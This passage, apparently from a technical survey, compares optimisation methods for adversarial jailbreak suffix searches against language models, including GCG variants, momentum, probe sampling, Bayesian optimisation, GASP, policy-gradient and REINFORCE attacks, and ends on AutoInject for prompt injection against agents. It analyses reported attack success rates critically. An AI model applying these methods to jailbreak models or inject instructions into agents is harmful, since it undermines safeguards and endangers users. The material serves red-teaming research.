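Xiao and colleagues applied this to GCG and two variants, I-GCG and GJO, which change the target text or loosen what the search requires of the answer. They ran each search three times on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used a classifier to judge the answers to 200 test requests. The partial versions of BOSS used average loss for the selection that the new rule did not make.

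| Search | One long run | New rule selects runs to continue | New rule selects final suffix | New rule selects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

For GCG, the full gain is 35 points, of which 11 appear when average loss selects the final suffix and 24 come from changing that selection rule. Those 24 points don't depend on wider exploration in the same way, since a long run could also save some of its suffixes and choose among them with the new rule. For GJO, 12.5 points appear when average loss selects the final suffix, and changing the rule adds 5.9. The paper doesn't test ten short runs with average loss for both choices, which would isolate the effect of breadth.

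Xiao and colleagues also tried the finished suffixes on seven other models. Averaging their per-model results gives 52.7% for one long GCG run and 68.7% for BOSS. The averages printed in the paper differ from these, in one case by more than five points. BOSS also did better in a second set of tests, which used suffixes found on another model, but the standard deviations in that table are, according to the paper, placeholders. The results are encouraging but need independent checking.

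With the total fixed at 500 steps, success on the other models was often highest with about ten initial runs. Starting more runs than that leaves fewer steps for continuing the best ones.

In the toy search, short runs can cause promising candidates to be dropped. If each run draws two of the six candidates at (a,a), it has a one-in-five chance of moving to a pair that contains b, so the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 89%. But those pairs have losses of 5.5 or 5.6, the highest of any end point. If the runs end after that step, a rule that keeps the four lowest losses would almost always drop them, even though one more step could have reached (b,b). BOSS has the same weakness if a promising run needs more than 30 steps before it looks better than the others.

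### Momentum remembers gradients, not failures

A search can also use its history without using rejected candidates. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, introduced a version of GCG called MAC, which builds its shortlists from a running average of gradients. If g_t is the gradient at the current suffix and m is the average, each step updates it to:

m_t = μ m_{t−1} + (1 − μ) g_t

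The setting μ controls how much weight past gradients get. When μ is 0, the method is identical to GCG. When it is 0.6, once the search is under way, the current gradient has a weight of 40%, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14.4%. This kind of averaging is common in training neural networks, where it smooths out gradients that vary between batches of data.

MAC computes gradients only at suffixes that the search has chosen. It uses the measured losses of rejected candidates to choose the next suffix, as GCG does, but leaves them out of its gradient average. Suppose a token's average is −0.8 and its new gradient is 0.2. With μ at 0.6, the new average is −0.4, so the token may stay on the shortlist even if the search tried it at the last step and found that it raised the loss. Momentum is therefore not negative feedback as defined here, and could even lead the search to retry a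 failed substitution.

Zhang and Wei tested MAC with 20 steps and 256 candidates per step. When the search found a separate suffix for each request, success on Vicuna-7B rose from 75.0% to at most 76.6%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. With μ at 0.8, success fell to 72.4%. When one suffix had to work for 20 training requests, average success rose more, from 38.1% to 48.6%. The search used one request at a time in these tests, so each new gradient reflected only that request, while the running average of gradients retained information about the others. However, results varied widely across the five runs, and an answer counted as a success if it merely avoided a list of refusal phrases.

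An independent comparison supports a modest benefit from momentum. *Claudini* (2026) measured the loss each method reached in five settings. GCG averaged 4.43, and MAC, which adds momentum, averaged 3.85. After 100 trials to tune each method's hyperparameters, the averages were 3.26 and 2.74. MAC's loss was still lower, but tuning reduced GCG's loss by 1.17, about twice the reduction from adding momentum without tuning. A method that does use rejected candidates should therefore also be compared with a well-tuned GCG.

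### What it costs to keep runners-up

A buffer of 128 suffixes takes only about 10 kilobytes. A gradient-guided search also needs the gradient at each suffix it expands. Storing gradients for the whole buffer would take about 330 megabytes, but recomputing one when needed takes a forward and a backward pass, which is little compute compared with measuring 512 candidates.

Outdated losses are a more serious problem. When a search adds a prompt, a runner-up whose stored loss covers fewer prompts looks better than it is, so best-first search may return to it without good reason. Measuring all 128 stored suffixes on the new prompt would prevent this, and would take a quarter of the compute of one GCG batch on that prompt. BOSS avoids this by comparing all its end points on the same 20 requests.

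Stored losses can be unreliable even when the prompts stay the same, because some commercial models return slightly different probabilities each time. Hayase and colleagues measured one prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in its loss. They didn't correct for this noise because the losses of the best and worst sequences in their buffer usually differed by at least 3. That gap narrowed when the search was making little progress, which is also when choosing well among runners-up would matter most.

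The biggest drawback is that less computation goes to the current best suffix. BOSS uses 180 of its 500 steps on six runs that it doesn't continue, and no suffix in its final pool comes from more than 80 consecutive steps. This trade-off is worthwhile if a long run would have stopped improving by then, but not if it would have kept finding better suffixes up to step 500.

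## Predicting the next losses from all measured losses

A search that keeps a buffer of runners-up uses a candidate's measured loss only to decide whether to return to that candidate. That loss can also help predict the losses of candidates that the search has not scored. Rejected candidates are as useful for this as the chosen one, since each supplies a sequence and its loss. A surrogate model is a predictor that takes little compute and is fitted to such data or checked against it. The search uses it to decide which candidates to measure exactly.

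### Estimating the gain from each change

The simplest surrogate keeps one number for each possible change, an estimate of how much that change would lower the loss. *Coordinate Descent with Bandit Sampling* (Salehi, Thiran and Celis, 2017) develops this idea for coordinate descent, which minimises a function of many variables by adjusting one at a time. Picking the variable at random wastes steps on variables that barely reduce the function, but finding the best one requires checking them all.

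Their method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, sees only the payout of the machine just played, and has to learn which one pays best while playing. Each variable i is a machine, and its payout r_i is the smallest drop in the function that adjusting the variable is sure to bring. The search keeps an estimate r̄_i for each variable. With probability ε it adjusts a random variable, and otherwise it adjusts the one with the highest estimate. It then updates the estimates:

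r̄_i ← r_i if i is the variable just adjusted; all other estimates stay the same

Standard bandit algorithms average all the rewards from each option. This one keeps only the latest, because the gain from updating one variable changes as the other variables change. The random picks stop the estimates for rarely chosen variables from getting too old, and every E steps the search recomputes all the estimates. In the experiments, ε was 1/2 and E was half the number of variables.

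The method comes with a guarantee. After an initial period t₀, the expected gap between the current value and the minimum is at most α / (2 + t − t₀) at step t, where α is proportional to:

1 / (ε/d² + (1 − ε)/(η²κ))

d is the number of variables. η lies between 1 and d, and is small when one variable accounts for much of the remaining gap. κ measures how outdated the estimates are. It is an upper limit on the ratio of the best available gain to the gain from the variable with the highest estimate. If κ is 1, the variable with the highest estimate is always the best one. If κ is very large, the second term is close to zero and the guarantee is about as weak as for random choice.

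On one classification task, the bandit version took 1.9 seconds to reach a target accuracy, compared with 11.8 seconds for random choice and 4.5 seconds for checking every variable at every step. On another task, it took one second, the same as random choice.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to tokens because it assumes a smooth, convex function, for which a formula gives r_i and no adjustment makes things worse. A token substitution has no such formula, and most substitutions raise the loss. It is also unclear what should count as a machine. If each of the 20 positions counts as a machine, GCG already tests each one about 26 times per step, and the result depends mostly on which token it tries there. If each substitution does, there are about 640,000 machines, more than twice the number of measurements in a full run.

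The estimates can also go badly out of date after a single move. At (a,a) in the toy search, putting b second raises the loss by 0.6 and putting c second lowers it by 0.6. Suppose a random pick then takes the search to (b,a). The old estimates still favour c for the second position. Choosing c would lower the loss by 0.6, but b would lower it by 2.5, so the ratio κ is already more than 4. At (c,c), the ratio has no meaning because no substitution lowers the loss.

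The bandit also differs from a search like GCG in that it moves after every trial and so never rejects a candidate, while GCG tries 512 candidates per step and moves to one. Updating an estimate from each of the 511 rejected candidates is a natural extension, but Salehi and colleagues left the use of several trials per step as an open question.

### Local measurements and average losses

Because a token's effect depends on its neighbours, single-token estimates can mislead under any update rule. After the first step of the toy search, the search knows one loss for each possible first token, always with a in second place. The full table gives a different ranking:

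| First token | Loss with a in second place | Average loss over all second tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5.0 | 5.05 |
| b | 5.5 | 4.625 |
| c | 4.7 | 4.725 |
| d | 5.8 | 5.275 |

Near (a,a), b looks like the second-worst first token, but it has the lowest average loss over all pairs. That average is low only because of (b,b); the other three pairs that start with b average about 5.17. The search therefore can't show that b is good until it measures (b,b). Its poor estimate for b makes that measurement less likely, so the estimate can stay wrong for a long time.

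Even if it were fitted to all 16 losses, a surrogate that adds one effect for the first token and one for the second would rank the pairs incorrectly. The best fit predicts each pair's loss as its first token's average plus its second token's average, minus the overall average of 4.92. It ranks (b,c) first, with a predicted loss of 4.31, though the true loss is 4.9. It predicts 4.41 for both (b,b) and (c,c), though their true losses are 3.0 and 4.1.

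A surrogate with a separate effect for every pair of tokens would fit the toy table exactly, but for a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, it would need about 190 billion effects. A full GCG run makes 256,000 measurements, which is too few to estimate even the 640,000 effects of single tokens. Knowledge of how tokens interact has to come from something other than these measurements, and another language model is an obvious source.

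### Probe sampling

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a small language model, called the draft model, to predict which candidates will do well on the target model. The main draft model is GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and the targets have about 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 processes the whole suffix, so its losses reflect interactions between tokens, though not necessarily the ones that affect the target's loss.

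The search draws 512 candidates as in GCG, and the draft model scores all of them. Meanwhile the target scores a random sample of 32, the probe set. The search then compares how the two models rank those 32, using Spearman's rank correlation:

α = 1 − 6 Σd_i² / (k(k² − 1))

Here k is the size of the probe set and d_i is the difference between candidate i's two ranks. If the target ranks four toy candidates (c,a), (a,d), (b,a), (d,a) and the draft model swaps the middle two, the squared differences add up to 2 and α is 0.8. The search next takes the (1 − α) × 512/8 candidates with the lowest draft losses and scores them on the target. It then moves to the candidate with the lowest target loss across this group and the probe set.

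With GPT-2 as the draft model, α averaged 0.45. That leaves about 35 candidates, so the target scores at most 67 per step instead of 512. (The paper prints the formula with a 3 in place of the 6. Under that version, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, and 0.45 would mean no agreement at all. The code in the appendix calls a standard routine, for which 0.45 is moderate agreement.)

The search rejects most of the probe set but uses its losses to decide how many other candidates get an exact score. This is weak negative feedback, because the search doesn't use the losses to correct the draft model's ranking and discards them at the end of the step. If GPT-2 keeps ranking a certain kind of good candidate near the bottom, the method has no way to fix it.

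On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, and success rose from 69% to 81% of 100 requests. On Vicuna-7B, the time fell from 4.8 to 2.3 seconds and success was almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also report a larger speed-up for Llama-2, 5.6 times, but that version adds simulated annealing, a separate change to the search that cut the time to 2.7 seconds on its own. Probe sampling also sped up AutoPrompt's harmless search for trigger words by 1.8 times, while accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.4% to 90.6%.

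Zhao and colleagues suggest that probe sampling succeeds more often than GCG, even though it is a shortcut, because the draft model's errors add useful randomness. One of their own tests makes this doubtful. On a separate set of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 66%, probe sampling on 85%, and probe sampling with the probe set enlarged to all 512 candidates on 87%. In the enlarged version, the target model scores every candidate and the search takes the best, exactly as GCG does. The draft model has no influence there, so the 21-point gap over GCG must come from something else, perhaps a difference in the code or luck. The same cause could explain much of the gain in the default version.

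Another test measures the value of the probe losses more directly. With α fixed at 0, the search always keeps the 64 candidates that the draft model ranks best, regardless of how well the two models agree. This gave 81% success at 3.0 seconds per step, compared with 85% at 2.6 seconds for the adaptive version. With only 100 requests, a four-point difference could easily be chance, so the adaptive rule mainly saves a little time.

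High agreement is not a reliable sign of a good draft model. Of the seven that Zhao and colleagues tried, Flan-T5 agreed most with Llama-2, with an average α of 0.61, but had the lowest success rate, 57%. A pruned version of Llama-2 agreed least, at 0.35, and had the highest success rate, 91%. Part of the reason is that high agreement shrinks the group that gets exact scores, to about 25 candidates for Flan-T5 and 42 for the pruned Llama. Also, the search only needs to find the best candidate, but a random probe set contains mostly mediocre ones, and two models can agree about those while disagreeing about which candidate is best.

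Li and colleagues later included probe sampling in their 2026 comparison for Faster-GCG. These are the results on Llama-2:

| Search | Candidates per step | Average loss | Attack success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 min |
| Probe sampling | 64 | 0.531 | 49.4% | 3.4 min |
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 min |
| Probe sampling | 512 | 0.421 | 56.8% | 12 min |

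At equal batch size, probe sampling was faster than GCG but reached a higher loss and a lower success rate. With 64 candidates, it also did worse than GCG on the three other models tested, by as much as 23 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring fewer candidates with GCG was a better way to save time than probe sampling. GCG with 64 candidates took 7 minutes and beat probe sampling with 512, which took 12 minutes.

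Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and probe sampling may work poorly with small batches. If its default proportions still applied, a batch of 64 would give a probe set of only four. Small batches don't explain the results with 512 candidates, though. The two papers also judged success differently, but that can't explain the higher losses, which don't depend on a judge.

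*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts gradients by applying a linear formula to the model's internal state. This made GCG 1.5 to 3 times faster at similar success rates, with the full batch still measured exactly. However, the formula is fitted to gradients rather than to the losses of rejected candidates, and it needs refitting for each model and type of prompt.

### Bayesian optimisation

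A draft model predicts the loss but doesn't estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate model that does both, usually a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar losses, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the inputs already measured.

Let y be the list of measured losses, K the table of similarities between the measured sequences, k(s) the similarities between a new sequence s and each measured one, μ the loss expected before any measurement, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted loss m(s) and its variance v(s) are:

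m(s) = μ + k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(s) = k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

The prediction starts from μ and shifts towards the losses of similar sequences. A rejected candidate with a high loss raises the predicted losses of its neighbours and makes those predictions more certain. An acquisition function combines the predicted loss m(s) with its variance v(s) to choose the next measurement. One common rule picks the sequence with the lowest m(s) − w√v(s), where a larger w directs the search towards sequences with less certain predictions.

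*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) applied this to text and protein classifiers. Its search replaces words with similar ones until the classifier makes a mistake, using only the classifier's scores. Earlier methods ranked the words by importance at the start and then changed each at most once, in that order. For a text of ten words with five options each, such a method searches 41 of the almost ten million possible versions.

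The method computes the similarity between two sequences as a product over positions. A position where the words match contributes 1, and a position i where they differ contributes exp(−1/β_i). A small β_i means that changing position i tends to change the score a lot. The search fits each β_i to the scores of all the sequences it has measured, successful or not, so it learns which positions matter as it runs.

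In the toy search, suppose each differing position halves the similarity, μ is 5.0 and there is no noise. After the search measures (a,a) and its six neighbours, m(s) for each unmeasured pair is 5.0 plus half of each token's separate effect. Putting b first raised the loss by 0.5 and putting b second raised it by 0.6, so the prediction for (b,b) is 5.0 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 5.55. For (c,c) it is 4.55. Of the nine unmeasured pairs, (b,b) has the second-highest prediction.

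The uncertainty doesn't help choose the next pair at this stage, because it is the same for all nine. A search that always measured the pair with the lowest predicted loss, refitting each time, would reach (b,b) eighth, with only (d,b) left to try. The surrogate isn't obviously at fault, because it has only the losses measured so far and a similarity based on matching tokens, and neither is evidence that two b's work well together.

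Computation is another obstacle. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the history makes fitting take eight times as long. For a full GCG run, the table K alone would fill about 260 gigabytes. Lee and colleagues divide the text into blocks of neighbouring positions and work on one block at a time, using only measurements made while that block was changing. They then keep a varied subset of those measurements, starting from a random sequence and repeatedly adding the one that differs most from its closest match in the subset. This selection ignores the losses, so it can drop a good candidate and keep a poor one.

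These searches found more successful changes with fewer queries than earlier methods in every experiment. However, they chose among a few synonyms for each word, while a suffix search chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position and will never measure most of them.

One way to avoid that problem is to search over whole texts. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) starts from a large pool of ready-made test inputs and fits a Gaussian process to all the inputs evaluated so far. It uses this surrogate to choose the next input, with an added term that favours inputs unlike those already collected. The term works like a softer visited record, discouraging both exact repeats and near-repeats.

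### GASP

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) combines a pool of whole texts with a generator that learns from the results. The generator is a language model trained to write readable suffixes. For each request, it writes a pool of suffixes, and its internal state provides a vector for each one. A Gaussian process fitted to these vectors predicts how well each suffix will work. Two suffixes can have similar vectors without sharing any words, so the Gaussian process can generalise between them where token matching can't.

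At each step the acquisition function picks a vector, and the search tries the corresponding suffix on the target. A separate language model scores the answer on 21 criteria, and the search updates the surrogate with the result. The search needs only the target's answers, not its gradients or probabilities. The acquisition function chooses only among the vectors of suffixes already in the pool, although Basani and Zhang describe the search as exploring a continuous space. So the surrogate only sets the order in which a finite list is tested, and it can't find a suffix that the generator did not write.

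The search then sorts the suffixes it has tested and uses them to retrain the generator. The best one becomes the preferred example y₊ and less successful ones become dispreferred examples y₋. The training loss has two parts:

L = ℓ_SFT(y₊) + λ ℓ_OR(y₊, y₋)

The first part makes the preferred suffix more likely. The second raises the generator's odds of writing the preferred suffix relative to its odds of writing the other. Rejected suffixes therefore lower the surrogate's predicted scores for similar suffixes in the current pool and change what the generator writes in later pools. The paper is inconsistent about whether higher scores are better. The surrogate step favors high scores, but the description of the training treats low scores as better, which would reverse the labels if taken literally.

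How well GASP performs depends on the test. It beat GCG on all five open models when Basani and Zhang used their own set of 100 requests, with one attempt per request and their own scoring method as the judge. The margin ranged from four points on Llama-2 and Llama-3 to 34 on Falcon-7B. GCG did better in all four single-attempt comparisons on two public benchmarks with two of those models. The choice of judge matters as much. With ten attempts on Llama-2, GASP's success rate was 64% by its own scoring method, 31% by the independent StrongREJECT method, and zero by a search for refusal phrases. The 64% figure deserves the least weight because the same scoring method guided the search.

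When Basani and Zhang removed the surrogate-guided search and retraining, the generator did much worse on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. That comparison doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect, since testing random suffixes from the pool and retraining on the results might have helped too. The attack also succeeded less often when they replaced the two-part training loss with ordinary fine-tuning, which learns only from examples to imitate. This is some evidence that the dispreferred suffixes add information that the preferred ones lack.

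## Lowering the probability of what failed

GASP retrains its generator to be less likely to produce suffixes like the ones that failed. Because the generator is a neural network, the effect of one failure on its other possible outputs is hard to work out. Other searches use simpler proposal distributions, for which this effect can be calculated. Lowering the probability of one candidate always raises the probability of others, and the update rule determines which ones.

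### Narrowing the search in bad directions

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which searches over lists of real numbers, such as the settings of a robot controller. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also updates a covariance matrix C, which determines how widely the draws spread in each direction. The original version updates C using only the better half of the batch. It adds variance in the directions where those candidates lie, and the variance in other directions slowly fades.

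In 2006, Jastrebski and Arnold introduced active CMA-ES, which also learns from the worst candidates. Akimoto and Hansen (2019), in *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies*, give its update. Without a further term that tracks the movement of the centre, it is:

C ← (1 − c Σwᵢ) C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ

Here yᵢ is the step from the centre to the candidate ranked i, divided by the search's current step size, and c is a learning rate. In the 2006 version, the best μ candidates each have a weight wᵢ of 1/μ, the worst μ each have −1/μ, and any others have 0. A positive weight increases the variance along yᵢ, and a negative weight reduces it.

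Suppose the search has two dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and c is 0.2. It draws a better candidate at (1, 0) and a worse one at (0, 1). The variance rises to 1.2 in the first direction and falls to 0.8 in the second. Because yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, rejecting (0, 1) also makes (0, −1) less likely. The rejection changes only the spread of the distribution, because the centre moves towards good candidates but never directly away from bad ones.

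Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Black-box optimization benchmarking of IPOP-saACM-ES and BIPOP-saACM-ES*, summarise results from two earlier papers, published in 2006 and 2010. The active version improved CMA-ES by a factor of up to 2 on 9 of 12 unimodal test functions, which have a single minimum, and it helped more in higher dimensions. In the 2012 paper's own tests, adding a surrogate model fitted to past candidates usually made the active version another two to four times faster on unimodal functions. The surrogate helped less on functions with several minima, which are more like suffix search.

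Negative weights can also break the search. If the worse candidate in the example lies at (0, 3), the new variance in that direction is 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8. A variance can't be negative, so the search has no valid distribution to draw its next batch from. To avoid this, C has to stay positive definite, meaning the variance is above zero in every direction. Jastrebski and Arnold kept the learning rate for negative weights small, which makes a failure unlikely but doesn't rule it out. According to Akimoto and Hansen, this precaution also makes the negative weights ineffective in large batches.

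Akimoto and Hansen instead rescale every bad step to a standard length before using it. In the example, this shortens (0, 3) to (0, 1.41), and the variance falls to 0.6. Rescaling also makes the comparison fairer, because a long step in a bad direction usually ranks below a short one, so the worst candidates may rank last partly because they are far from the centre. If the combined update would still shrink the distribution too much, they scale the update down so that no direction loses more than three-quarters of its variance in a single update.

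In 2019 they recommended the active update as the default. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) offers it as an on/off setting in a framework with more than 14 million possible variants of the search.

### From directions to tokens

Active CMA-ES can't search over suffixes directly, because tokens have no directions in which to narrow a distribution. Population-based incremental learning, which Shumeet Baluja introduced in 1994, works on discrete strings. For each position i in a string of bits, it stores the probability pᵢ of drawing a 1. After scoring a batch, it moves every probability towards the best string b:

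pᵢ ← (1 − α) pᵢ + α bᵢ

The version with negative examples then compares the best string with the worst. Wherever the two differ, it moves the probability further towards the best string's bit, using a second learning rate β. Suppose all probabilities start at 0.5, α is 0.1 and β is 0.075. If the best string is 110 and the worst is 100, the first probability rises to 0.55 and the third falls to 0.45. The second rises to 0.584, because the strings differ only at that position. The search therefore doesn't lower the probability of bits that the worst string shares with the best one.

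When a search over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens lowers the probability of one token, there are many ways to divide that probability among the rest. With bits there is only one, because all of it goes to the other value.

### One rejection among four tokens

Reinforcement learning usually settles this with a policy gradient. The search gives each token k a number z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

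p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Let A_a be the advantage of token a, which is its score minus a baseline. The search wants to increase the expected advantage, J = Σ_a p_a A_a. The derivative of p_a equals p_a times the derivative of log p_a, so:

∂J/∂z_k = Σ_a p_a A_a ∂log p_a/∂z_k

This is an average over tokens, weighted by how often the search draws them. The search can therefore estimate it by drawing one token a and calculating A_a ∂log p_a/∂z_k.

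The softmax formula gives log p_a = z_a − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is 1 if k is the drawn token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log of the sum is p_k. With a step size of η, the update is therefore:

z_k ← z_k + η A_a (1[k = a] − p_k)

The expression 1[k = a] is the one-hot vector for the drawn token. A negative advantage lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability.

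Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The search draws the second, which turns out badly and receives an advantage of −1. This table compares the effect of an update with a step size of 1 to the effect of banning the second token and multiplying the other probabilities by the same factor.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after update | Probability after a ban |
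|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.877 | 0.875 |
| Second | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Third | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The search has measured only the second token, but the first has become much more likely and the other two have each lost about a third or more of their probability. The logits of those two rose, but the first token's logit rose much more. Banning the second token would have raised the first token's probability about as much, but it would also have made the other two more likely.

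The rejection raises the first token's probability more than rewarding that token would. If the search had drawn the first token and given it an advantage of +1, its probability would have risen only to 0.786.

The opposite happens when the most likely token fails. An advantage of −1 for the first token lowers its probability to 0.596 and raises the probability of all the others. Because the search draws the most likely token most often, these corrections prevent a steady drift towards it when all tokens are equally good. However, a search that takes large steps and draws few samples may make an untested token very unlikely before a correction occurs.

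### Which samples produce the advantage

In the toy search, the policy gradient initially makes the best pair less likely. Suppose all four tokens start with a probability of 0.25 at each position, and the search has the losses of (a,a) and its six neighbours. For each position, it sets each token's advantage to the average loss of the four tokens tried there minus the token's own loss, so a lower loss gives a higher advantage.

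With a in the second position, the average loss is 5.25. Putting b first gives a loss of 5.5, so b has an advantage of −0.25 there. Applying the update for all four tokens with a step size of 1 lowers b's probability in the first position from 0.25 to 0.178. In the second position, b has an advantage of −0.55 and its probability falls to 0.131. If the search draws the two positions independently, the chance of drawing (b,b) falls from 6.3% to 2.3%. The search can still find (b,b), which a permanent ban on b would prevent.

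The result depends on which pairs the search draws. All seven pairs in this example contain an a. If the search drew both tokens at random from the full vocabulary, b would have a below-average loss in either position, so the update would tend to make it more likely. This advantage disappears once the search draws mostly a and c. When the second token is always one of those two, the average loss is 5.2 with b first, 4.7 with a first and 4.4 with c first. A search that concentrates on a and c too early will therefore keep pairing b with tokens that give it a high loss.

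### Why the baseline matters

Any baseline that doesn't depend on the drawn token leaves the average update unchanged, because the terms 1[k = a] − p_k average to zero over the draws. But it can greatly reduce the random variation between updates. For example, if every token has a reward of 1 and the search uses no baseline, whichever token it draws gains probability. Subtracting a baseline of 1 makes every advantage zero, so the distribution stays the same.

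The baseline also determines which candidates count as failures. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to propose token substitutions that make a language model give wrong or unsafe answers. Its update uses the reward without a baseline. The reward is a weighted average of the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label and the similarity of the new text to the original.

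Suppose a substitution raises the target's confidence by 0.1, but the similarity is 0.9. With equal weights, the reward is 0.4, and because it is positive, the update makes the unsuccessful substitution more likely. The network can still learn to prefer better substitutions, because their higher rewards reinforce them more strongly, but it needs more samples to do so.

Another version in the paper passes the confidence drop through a sigmoid function, which makes that part of the reward positive for every candidate. No reward design was consistently best. This suggests that the sign of the reward mattered little in these tests, but the similarity term may have kept most rewards positive in every version.

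The trained network did better than its untrained counterpart in all six comparisons against models that generate answers. But the untrained network had learned from neither successes nor failures, so these comparisons don't show how much the failures contributed. The reported number of queries also excludes those made during training. The authors argue that training queries matter less because they train offline against cheaper models.

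### Clipping and old rejections

Reusing old rejections could save evaluations, but doing so is riskier than reusing successes. When the advantage is positive, the update approaches zero as the token's probability approaches 1, but a negative advantage can keep lowering the logit by nearly η each time, even when the token's probability is already close to zero.

Drawing new samples limits this effect, because the search rarely draws a token it has already made unlikely. Replaying an old sample removes that limit. Suppose the search applies the rejection from the four-token example three times, recalculating the probabilities after each update. The first token's probability rises to 0.986 and the third's falls from 0.08 to 0.010, even though the search measured only the second token, and only once.

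A common correction multiplies each sample's advantage by a ratio ρ, the candidate's current probability divided by its probability when the search drew it. After the first update in the example, ρ is 0.056 / 0.20, or 0.28, so a replay has about a quarter of the original weight. Clipping adds a limit. The search maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When the advantage is negative, the expression becomes constant once ρ falls below 1 − ε, so the sample no longer lowers the probability. If ε is 0.2, this happens when the second token's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

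Clipping can't prevent the first update from going too far, so the search still needs small steps. The first update starts with ρ equal to 1, where clipping has no effect, and a step size of 1 lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.056.

Clipping also doesn't limit the weight of an old rejection if the candidate has since become more likely. If the candidate is now ten times as likely as when the search drew it, its negative advantage counts ten times as much. A few such samples can dominate an update and make training unstable. The old advantage may be wrong too, because the other tokens in the suffix may have changed.

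### Negative weights for responses

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses negative weights differently. REINFORCE is the policy-gradient method derived above. Here the policy is the target model, and the samples are its responses to the current suffix. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the search can change the responses only by changing the suffix.

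Instead of using the probability of one fixed target text, the method collects several responses and has a separate model, called a judge, score how well each meets the goal. For responses y₁ to y_K with rewards r₁ to r_K, the loss of suffix s is:

L(s) = −Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) log p(yᵢ | x, s)

The baseline bᵢ is the average reward of the other responses. If four responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has an advantage of 0.8 and each of the others about −0.27. The search therefore favours suffixes that make the first response more likely and the others less likely.

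These samples are not rejected suffixes. Rejected suffixes have no effect on later proposals, as in GCG, so using these samples is not negative feedback as defined here. It still provides useful evidence about whether negative weights improve a search.

If every response fails equally, all the advantages are zero and give the search no direction. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues adjust the baseline, in effect adding an imaginary response with a reward of 0.1 to the average. Four responses with a reward of 0 then each have an advantage of −0.025, so the search moves slightly away from all of them.

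They tested the new loss with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts a continuous version of the prompt and converts it back to tokens. These are the attack success rates on 200 test cases:

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
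| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG results could be inflated, because the same judge provided the rewards during the search and determined which attacks succeeded at the end. The PGD searches used a different judge for each role and also improved on all five models, by an average of 16 percentage points compared with 25 for GCG. So at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on using the same judge for both.

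Geisler and colleagues ran their ablations on 50 test cases, so each case accounts for two percentage points. They started with the fixed target and added other responses to the loss. Adding a random response from the model brought no improvement. Adding the most likely successful response found so far helped substantially, and also including the model's most likely response gave the best result.

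The random response is the paper's closest test of negative weights, because most random responses early in the search fail and so have negative advantages. The lack of improvement suggests that moving away from a random failure adds little. However, the search used this response only to shortlist substitutions, not to choose among the measured candidates. No ablation removes only the negative weights while keeping the same responses.

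A separate ablation on Llama 3 compared the two steps where GCG uses the loss, shortlisting substitutions and choosing among the resulting candidates. Using the new loss only to choose among candidates gave most of the benefit. Even random substitutions did much better than standard GCG when the search chose among them with the new loss. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a batch of 512 candidates is varied enough that the shortlist matters little.

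### Training a suffix generator on its own failures

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, apply negative weights to failed suffixes themselves. Their method, AutoInject, studies prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or other document make an AI agent take an action that its user didn't request. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes groups of suffixes, and a simulated agent tests each one. The search then updates the generator using group-relative advantages:

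Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

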